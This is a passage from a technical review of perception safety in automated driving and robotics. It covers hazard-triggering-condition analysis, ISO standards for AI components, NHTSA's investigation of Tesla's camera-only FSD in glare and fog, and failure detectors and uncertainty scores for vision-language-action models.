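where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the most it could accelerate during that time, and b its braking deceleration. With their values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 and 5 metres per second squared), d is 40 metres. Suppose a wet road reduces the real braking to 3 metres per second squared. A robot travelling at constant speed then needs 46 metres to stop and hits the object at about 21 km/h, although its lidars measured the distance perfectly. The remedy in the analysis was to detect rain and lower b in the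 formula, which with b = 3 raises d to 57 metres.

This kind of analysis takes little effort and gives a reason for each entry that another engineer can check, but its results depend on who takes part. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added conditions one at a time to make the cause of each hazard easier to identify, and described this as a first iteration. This method can't find hazards that occur only when two conditions are combined.

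### Ontologies

To make the search rely less on memory, Xing and colleagues wrote two ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. The first covers the car's surroundings and separates objects the car must react to, such as vehicles, from matter it can drive through, such as rain or dust. The second covers the stages of perception, in which the sensor receives a signal and turns it into data, and the software then extracts features and identifies the object. Linking an entry in the first to a stage in the second, through a property such as colour or reflectivity, gives a candidate triggering condition.

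The links fall into two patterns. In the first, a physical condition such as fog spoils the data. In the second, the data are good but the object is hard to recognise. Xing and colleagues give the example of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera system didn't recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

For a self-driving road sweeper, the method produced 87 triggering conditions. Xing and colleagues tested 20 of them in the field, and eight made the vehicle behave dangerously. This high yield suggests that the catalogue led them to real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many conditions were missing from the 87. The method searches the ontology thoroughly, but only for conditions involving what people chose to include in it.

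### Searching the data

A third approach starts from recorded failures. Engineers collect many encounters with other vehicles, mark those in which the network missed the vehicle, and look for conditions under which misses are unusually common.

Suppose low sun occurs in 5 percent of encounters and a wet road in 10 percent, independently of each other. The network misses 20 percent of vehicles when both occur, because the road reflects the sun, and 0.1 percent otherwise. A test in low sun on a dry road would show only the usual 0.1 percent miss rate, and so would a test on a wet road under cloud. In 10,000 recorded encounters, about 50 would combine the two conditions. The network would miss about 10 vehicles in those 50 encounters, roughly as many as in the other 9,950.

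The search needs labels for sun and wet roads, and evidence that a vehicle was there, perhaps from a radar or from later images. It also produces false discoveries. With 20 conditions at three levels each, there are 1,710 pairs of levels to compare. At a 1 percent significance level, about 17 would look dangerous by chance, so engineers have to confirm each finding on new data.

Engineers can construct combinations instead of waiting for them to occur. Combinatorial testing chooses a small set of scenarios that covers every pair of levels, and a few dozen scenarios are enough for 20 such conditions. Patel and colleagues describe one such method and note that it still depends on expert knowledge. Running each pair only once would also miss the wet-road failure four times out of five.

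The three approaches work best together because experts and ontologies can suggest labels for the data, and the data can show which combinations matter. All three will miss a condition that nobody labels or thinks of.

### Weak spots that physics doesn't predict

An engineer can work out many of the conditions under which a radar or lidar will fail before building it. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the maximum range grows only with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects. If a radar can detect a truck at 200 metres, it can detect an object that reflects a hundredth as much only within 200/100^(1/4) = 63 metres. A lidar whose beams are 2 degrees apart has gaps of 1.7 metres between them at 50 metres, so a tyre on the road can fall between two beams.

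Physics also explains the first half of the low-sun chain, up to the washed-out image, but it can't predict what the network will do with 31 levels of contrast. Xing and colleagues call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical and look instead at features such as colour, texture and shape. This is a sensible substitute, but it assumes that the network relies on features people would name. A network may also fail on a pattern of texture and background that has no name.

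When perception fails in a recognisable condition such as low sun, a car can avoid operating in it, a driver can understand the restriction, and a tester can reproduce the condition. None of this is possible when the images that cause a failure have nothing recognisable in common, so such a failure is hard to manage even after someone finds it. An out-of-distribution detector may flag some of these images, but probably not all.

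Retraining can also change the conditions under which a network fails. A radar's range equation stays the same after a software update, but a network retrained on thousands of new glare images may start to miss vehicles in tunnels. The earlier analysis then describes a network that is no longer in use. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate in one condition is below 1 percent takes 299 independent encounters without a miss. Each release would therefore need about 26,000 encounters to cover 87 conditions, and over a million to cover every pair of them.

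Simulation makes numbers like these less daunting. But it is weakest for the conditions the engineer most needs to test, because a simulated glare image is useful only if the network responds to it as it would to a real one.

### Rules for AI components

ISO published an additional specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, summarise it as a complement to the two older standards. It applies when an AI model contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. Several of its provisions respond directly to the problems above:

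- **Requirements:** developers derive specific safety requirements for the AI system, partly from the functional insufficiencies they find.
- **Data:** each of these requirements has a traceable link to requirements for the dataset. If the network must find vehicles in glare, the dataset must contain enough of them.
- **Monitoring:** developers watch for new risks after release and have a way to respond.
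- **Changes:** a modified AI system needs a new approval before it goes back into use.

The last provision means that approval doesn't carry over automatically to a retrained network. Even with the specification, the network has to be tested again.

Abbaspour and colleagues also argue that developers leave some components out of this work by mistake. The functional safety standard, ISO 26262, rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure), and how easily people can control it. Each hazard then gets a safety integrity level from A to D, or the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough. Developers often conclude that a QM component can't cause harm.

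Their counterexample is a system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. While the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, the software places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then follows a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. The functional safety analysis rates severity as 2 out of 3, exposure as 2 out of 4 and controllability as 2 out of 3, which gives QM. An exposure of 3 would have given level A. ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation is, so this hazard needs that assessment despite its QM rating.

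Abbaspour and colleagues are right that a QM label doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. ISO's overview assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 and makes no exception for QM components, so their argument corrects a misreading of the standards more than it exposes a gap in them. Their example also doesn't establish that the risk is too high, because they assume that it exceeds the acceptance criterion to continue the demonstration.

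Their sample requirements show how difficult the next step is. The software must correctly identify whether it is on a permitted road at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. The car must also call the driver and slow down when its confidence falls below 0.80, but this rule is useful only if the confidence is calibrated.

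### Tesla's camera-only system

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a real case of the low-sun chain since October 2024. The investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras were degraded.

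NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 18, 2026) closed the first stage of the investigation. It counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne particles, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

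An alert immediately before impact comes too late to be useful, as it did in Tempe. In the low-sun example, the car had two seconds to detect the problem. If the system waits until a collision is obvious, neither it nor the driver has enough time to respond.

One of the nine crashes, in November 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

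NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day in March. The document that opened this second stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles, adds six incidents for study, and raises concerns about the detection software "both as originally deployed and later updated". According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

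Nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes the count could therefore be too low. The labelling limits would also have made it hard for Tesla to find triggering conditions in its own data.

On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), parts of which resemble a triggering-condition analysis. NHTSA asks which visibility conditions reduce the system's ability to detect the path ahead, which ones FSD can't recognise, and in which ones it stays engaged or hands over control. It also asks for each sensor's maximum detection distance and relative-speed accuracy in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer would need much the same figures to choose a measurement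 variance for each condition.

Other requests concern the detection software. NHTSA wants the software's counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. The detector therefore appears to be a learned component too, with its own triggering conditions. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Finally, it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

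The letter contrasts these concerns with Tesla's public statements. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road when supervision matters most. Under ISO 21448, a proper understanding of a function's limits is essential to safety.

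Tesla had until August 12 to answer, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false braking to September 23. Some of the answers may not be made public, since Tesla can ask for confidential treatment. It did so for an earlier response in the same investigation, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists.

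Tesla publicly defends the system by pointing to improvements. On an April 2025 earnings call, the company said a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind it. If the technique works as described, it would break the low-sun chain at the second step, but the cameras still wouldn't see through dust or thick fog.

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users in the United States. It claimed a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations, according to IT之家's *特斯拉海外推出FSD v15* (2026). We can't tell from this overall figure whether FSD improved in poor visibility. If it means that failures fell to a twenty-fifth of their former number, the remaining 4 percent could all be failures in glare and fog, with no improvement in those conditions.

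## Foundation models that output actions directly

A network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, as Tesla's does, doesn't have to compute the distance to the truck ahead. Many robots now work the same way, using vision-language-action models (VLAs). Most of the safeguards described so far need an estimate such as that distance, so researchers have built other safeguards for VLAs, most of which predict whether the current task will fail.

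### How a VLA produces an action

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a cup in a box. For each decision, the model goes through these steps:

1. It divides the camera images into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and converts each piece into a list of numbers. The arm's measured position is another input.
2. A large pretrained network combines these lists, layer by layer, into internal features.
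3. An action head converts the features into commands. For an arm these are usually seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) studies OpenVLA, which divides the range of each number in an action into bins and computes a probability for every bin. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes SmolVLA, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in ten small steps to form a chunk of 50 successive actions. A different random start can lead to a different chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and plans again. A driving VLA usually outputs a path for the next few seconds instead of gripper movements.

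### What disappears with the estimate

With an explicit controller, an engineer can work back from the command to the estimate. The cruise control with a gain of 0.8 commands the car to widen the gap by 4 metres only if it estimates that the gap is 5 metres too short, and the engineer can check that estimate against a radar. The engineer can't do the same with a VLA's command to brake at 30 percent, because the cause could be a near vehicle, a slow one farther away, or a red light.

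When a model outputs actions directly, the filter also loses its prediction step. A filter can predict the next reading of a gap because physics limits how much the gap can change between two images. It can't predict the next command this way, because a good driver may change plans completely when a ball rolls into the road.

The closest equivalent to a filter's innovation is the difference between overlapping chunks. If a model plans eight actions and the robot carries out four before the model plans again, the rest of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. A method called STAC measures how much the two differ. But both plans come from the same network, so they can make the same mistake. In the low-sun example, both plans hold 25 metres per second, so the difference is zero while the car closes on the truck. A filter that lost the truck would at least have had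 a missing measurement and a growing variance.

### The dispute over explicit estimates

The best argument for direct models is that any hand-chosen interface discards information. The cruise control passes on distance and relative speed, but a driver also uses cues that the state x leaves out, such as the brake lights two cars ahead or a load that is starting to slip. A direct model can learn to use these cues, and its training rewards good actions instead of accurate values for quantities that may not matter. The argument is even stronger for a robot folding a towel, since nobody has a good way to describe a towel's shape with a few numbers.

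The argument for keeping an estimate is that engineers can check it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review, calls interpretable outputs indispensable for diagnosing failures.

Developers have invested in both designs. Like Tesla, Physical Intelligence (π0.5) and NVIDIA (GR00T-N1.7) build models that go from images to robot actions. Mercedes-Benz led the 2026 KalmanNet project described earlier, which gives every road user an explicit position and covariance. Some designs fall in between, such as an end-to-end planner from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group that produces interpretable intermediate outputs.

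Models that output actions directly need some kind of check. *SAFE* (2025) reports that VLAs succeed in up to 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at new ones.

### Detectors trained on past failures

*SAFE* also introduced a failure detector of the same name. It reads the VLA's internal features just before the action head and passes them to a small network, which outputs a failure score at every step. The network trains on successful and failed attempts at several tasks, and the only label it needs is whether each attempt succeeded.

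The usual measure for such detectors is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four simulated tests, the two versions of SAFE scored about 0.82 on tasks from training and 0.78 on unseen tasks. Scores based on the action probabilities of OpenVLA and a similar model reached only 0.54 to 0.62 on unseen tasks.

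Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that, with α = 0.1, at most 10 percent of new successful attempts should cause an alarm. This guarantee covers only tasks like those in the calibration set. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, address both the missed failures and the timing of alarms. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the steps before a failure, whereas SAFE trains on every step of a failed attempt, including those after the failure. They choose a threshold that limits false alarms and guarantees that a minimum share of failures is caught in time. If the calibration data can't support both requirements, the method returns no threshold.

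The score is the share of failures caught before they happened, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40 percent. Raising alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20 percent. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG scored between 26 and 48 percent and the better version of SAFE between 25 and 51 percent, depending on the test. VLA-TuG's clearest advantage came when training had left out a whole skill, such as stacking (39 percent against 30). Its 26 percent came from a real robot, where its early warnings were only slightly better than chance.

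VLA-TuG returned a threshold in 7 to 10 of 14 simulated runs of the calibration procedure, depending on the limit. On familiar tasks, both limits held every time. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of the runs with a threshold, compared with at most 21 percent for ordinary conformal thresholds. Part of that gap may be because VLA-TuG returned no threshold in the hardest runs. On familiar tasks, the conformal thresholds met their limit in only 57 to 71 percent of runs, as expected, because their guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

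Limiting both kinds of error makes it possible to calculate what an alarm means. If a share π of attempts fail, the detector catches at least β of them and false alarms occur in at most α of the successes, then

probability that an alarm is right ≥ π β / (π β + (1 − π) α)

If a failure detector flags 60 percent of failed attempts (β = 0.6) and 20 percent of successful ones (α = 0.2), 75 percent of its alarms are correct when half of all attempts fail, but only 3 percent are correct when one in 100 fails. A useful detector may therefore become useless as the robot gets more reliable.

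### Confidence over the course of a task

A robot's chance of success changes as it works. It may be 60 percent at the start, 90 percent once the gripper holds the cup, and almost zero if the cup falls. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a predictor f to follow these changes. For an attempt with T steps and outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the loss is

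Σ [f(t) − f(t + 1)]² + [f(T) − y]²

with the sum running over all steps before the last. Only the final prediction learns directly from the outcome, and each earlier one learns from the prediction that follows it. Suppose attempts that reach a firm grip succeed 90 percent of the time. The steps leading to the grip then learn a value near 0.9, even from an attempt in which the robot later dropped the cup. Training every step on the final outcome would label all of that attempt's good early steps as failures.

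The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For SAFE's recurrent network on unseen tasks, the new loss lowered the score from 0.172 to 0.097 in a simulation with the π0 model and from 0.288 to 0.215 on a real Franka arm. Exactly half of the Franka attempts had failed, so always answering "50 percent" would have scored 0.25. On these tasks, SAFE's original predictor was worse than this constant guess, and the improved one is modestly better. With the π0-FAST model in simulation, however, the new loss worsened the score from 0.148 to 0.163.

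The method can also use the model's action probabilities alone, which helps when a company doesn't release the model itself. For OpenVLA in simulation, this version had the best Brier score on unseen tasks, 0.197. On a real WidowX arm it scored 0.192, and a version that reads the internal features did better, at 0.153. Raw action probabilities are a poor guide to whether a task is going well, because some uncertainty doesn't affect the outcome. If human demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random while moving the arm, the model's gripper predictions will be uncertain even when the task is going well.

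Godwin instead retrained OpenVLA itself to make its action probabilities higher in successful attempts. The AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but average task success fell from 58 to 55 percent. That drop may be chance, but retraining can make the model worse at its task, whereas correcting a filter's R does not affect the radar. A simple linear readout of the unchanged model's features had an AUC of 0.64.

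### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

Other detectors need no examples of failure. One samples several actions for the same image and measures how much they differ. It detects situations where several actions are reasonable, but misses cases where the model is consistently wrong. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a robot that picked up a bowl correctly and then put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved.

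Lee and Har therefore make small random changes to the network's weights and compare the actions of the original model and four altered copies. This resembles an ensemble but requires no extra training. In 6,000 simulated attempts with moved objects, new backgrounds or altered objects, the average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for sampled actions. On the hardest set it was only 0.64. The alarm threshold is the second highest score among 50 successful attempts in unaltered scenes. This limits false alarms to 5 percent in those scenes, but the limit is not guaranteed in altered ones. When the method detected a failure, the alarm came on average just over halfway through the attempt.

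Another method, ConfidenceVLA, rewords the instruction several times and averages the model's confidence over the versions. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *VLAConf* and measured a Brier score of 0.165 during execution. Always predicting the robot's 78 percent success rate would have scored 0.173, which is only slightly worse. Each estimate also took 0.7 seconds. Their own method compares internal features with those from successful demonstrations, and it scored 0.107 in under a tenth of the time. For tests in altered conditions, though, they recalibrated it with labelled attempts from those conditions, which an engineer won't have for an unforeseen shift.

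Keller and colleagues compute something that looks very much like a Kalman variance. If the model had trained on a single example whose features have a similarity of k to the current ones, their score would be

u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ)

The score u is the variance after a Kalman update with a prior variance of 1, a covariance of k and measurement noise λ. A similarity k of 0.5 gives about 0.75, and an identical input gives almost zero. But u has no units and measures how well the training examples cover the current input. An unfamiliar input may be harmless. For example, u separated reworded instructions from the originals almost perfectly, even though rewording leaves the correct action unchanged.

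Predicting which attempts at the same task would fail was much harder. The better of the two scores had an AUC of 0.61. Across different tasks, the number of training demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well as any learned score. Almost half of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score computed at the start can predict.

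### A bound on the action

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) comes closest to providing a bound that a controller could use. It samples ten candidate actions and predicts how far each is from what a human expert would have done. A conformal correction turns each prediction into an upper limit that should hold for 90 percent of candidates. The robot then carries out the candidate with the lowest predicted deviation. In simulation, this raised task success from 56 to 73 percent, compared with 66 percent for averaging the candidates.

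In principle, a controller could treat a bounded deviation as a disturbance. If the expert's action would leave the gripper 5 centimetres from an obstacle and the deviation is at most 2 centimetres, at least 3 centimetres remain. But this requires knowing that the expert's action would be safe here. The 90 percent also applies to a single sampled candidate, not to the one with the lowest score, whose deviation the predictor is more likely to have underestimated. Even without that problem, if misses were independent, ten consecutive decisions would all stay within their limits only 35 percent of the time.

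SentryVLA's second score has the same form as the NIS. It takes the difference between the model's current internal features and their average in successful demonstrations, and scales it by the features' covariance. The NIS instead uses the difference between a measurement and the filter's physical prediction. The table gives the AUC on unseen tasks in four sets from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

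| Task set | SAFE (simpler version) | SentryVLA (both scores combined) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Warning quality depends far more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of detector. An engineer who tested only on the first set of tasks would expect excellent warnings but get little better than guesses on the second set.

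### Why a failure score can't serve as a margin

Most of these scores predict an event at the end of a task, whereas a covariance describes the current physical error in the units the controller uses. The cruise control's safety rule limits the car's speed to v + 0.5 (estimated gap − ε − 10), where v is the speed of the vehicle ahead and ε is an error bound in metres. A detector's prediction of a 20 percent chance of failure doesn't provide a value for ε, because the same 20 percent could describe a gap estimate that is 12 metres too long or a parcel that the robot may put on the wrong shelf.

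A success probability is also valid only while the current policy stays in control. When a safety filter changes the commands, the policy ends up in situations that the predictor wasn't trained on, and the probability is no longer reliable.

Failure scores are still useful for deciding when to stop, hand over or switch to a backup. When Lyu and colleagues' arm worked near the edge of its reach, the unmodified model triggered the arm's protective stop in all 20 trials. With the feature monitor, the arm halted early in 16 trials and reached the protective stop in four. But detectors that catch fewer than half of failures in time are far less reliable than the monitor in Thys and colleagues' landing design, which may miss only one vision failure in 1,000.

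### A separate estimator and limits on commands

An engineer can restore the estimate by running a conventional estimator beside the model. In the earlier low-sun example, the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind a truck travelling at 15, and the VLA doesn't react to the truck. A radar with its own Kalman filter estimates the gap, and the engineer has established an error bound of ε = 3 metres. The safety rule leaves the VLA's command unchanged until the estimated gap reaches 33 metres, where the permitted speed equals the car's speed of 25. It then brakes the car at 5 metres per second squared at first and more gently later. This keeps the estimated gap from falling below 13 metres, so the true gap is always at least 10.

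This result holds even if the VLA is completely wrong about the truck, provided the estimator is right and the car can brake as ordered. All the earlier questions about R, gates and rare errors now apply to the radar, where engineers have better answers. The estimator shouldn't share the VLA's backbone, because then both could miss the same truck.

This design also brings back a hand-chosen interface, though only for the safety limit. The rule can't protect against anything the estimator doesn't track, such as a slipping load. A fixed minimum of 10 metres would also stop the car from moving up close to the car ahead in a traffic queue, so the engineer needs different rules for different situations.

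Checks against physical limits require less information. Driving around a bend of 100 metres radius at 25 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 25²/100 = 6.25 metres per second squared. If a wet road allows only 5 metres per second squared, software can reject the path without using the model's reasons for it. An arm's protective stop works on a similar principle. But driving straight at 25 metres per second is well within physical limits, so this kind of check would not have prevented the car from hitting the truck.

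### Does a predicted distance drive the action?

Developers can also train the model to output quantities such as distances or object positions alongside its actions. These quantities have units, so a filter can predict them and a gate can test them. Passing that test is evidence about the action only if the action depends on the same information.

Suppose a model's distance output relies on the apparent size of the vehicle ahead, while its braking relies mostly on brake lights. In ordinary traffic the two agree, because a vehicle that slows down shows its brake lights and gets closer. If the car then approaches a vehicle whose brake lights don't work, the distance output correctly falls from 33 metres to 25 and passes every gate, but the model doesn't slow the car.

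*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and its route caused large drops. The written reasoning therefore seems to have been mostly a by-product. The same could be true of a distance output, although it differs from text.

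A good score on a test that compares a planned path with a recorded human drive is weak evidence that the planner uses what it perceives. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that removing the perception input left scores on such tests almost unchanged, because the scores depended mostly on the car's own motion.

Training on auxiliary outputs may also matter less than one would expect. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), a planner called TransFuser scored 83.6 when it was also trained to detect objects and map its surroundings, and did almost as well without that training, scoring 82.6. This doesn't show whether the planner used the detections and map when it had learned to produce them.

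Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA, appears to respond to the right objects. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) digitally removed objects from images of 210 driving scenes and recorded how the model's planned path changed. Vehicles and pedestrians in its path had the most influence, and traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Because the experiment changed the input, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that these objects affect the plan. However, a model can react to a vehicle's presence and still misjudge its distance.

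*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that existing driving evaluations don't directly test whether the content of a model's written reasoning explains its path, and proposes changing the reasoning and measuring the effect. An engineer could test a distance output similarly by altering the internal features it is computed from until it changes from 33 metres to 20, then checking whether the model brakes. If the model doesn't brake, a gate on that output offers no protection. If it does, the result applies only to the scenes tested. To guarantee by design that the action depends on the checked quantities, the developer would have to make them the action head's only inputs, which would bring back the hand-chosen interface that direct models were meant to remove.
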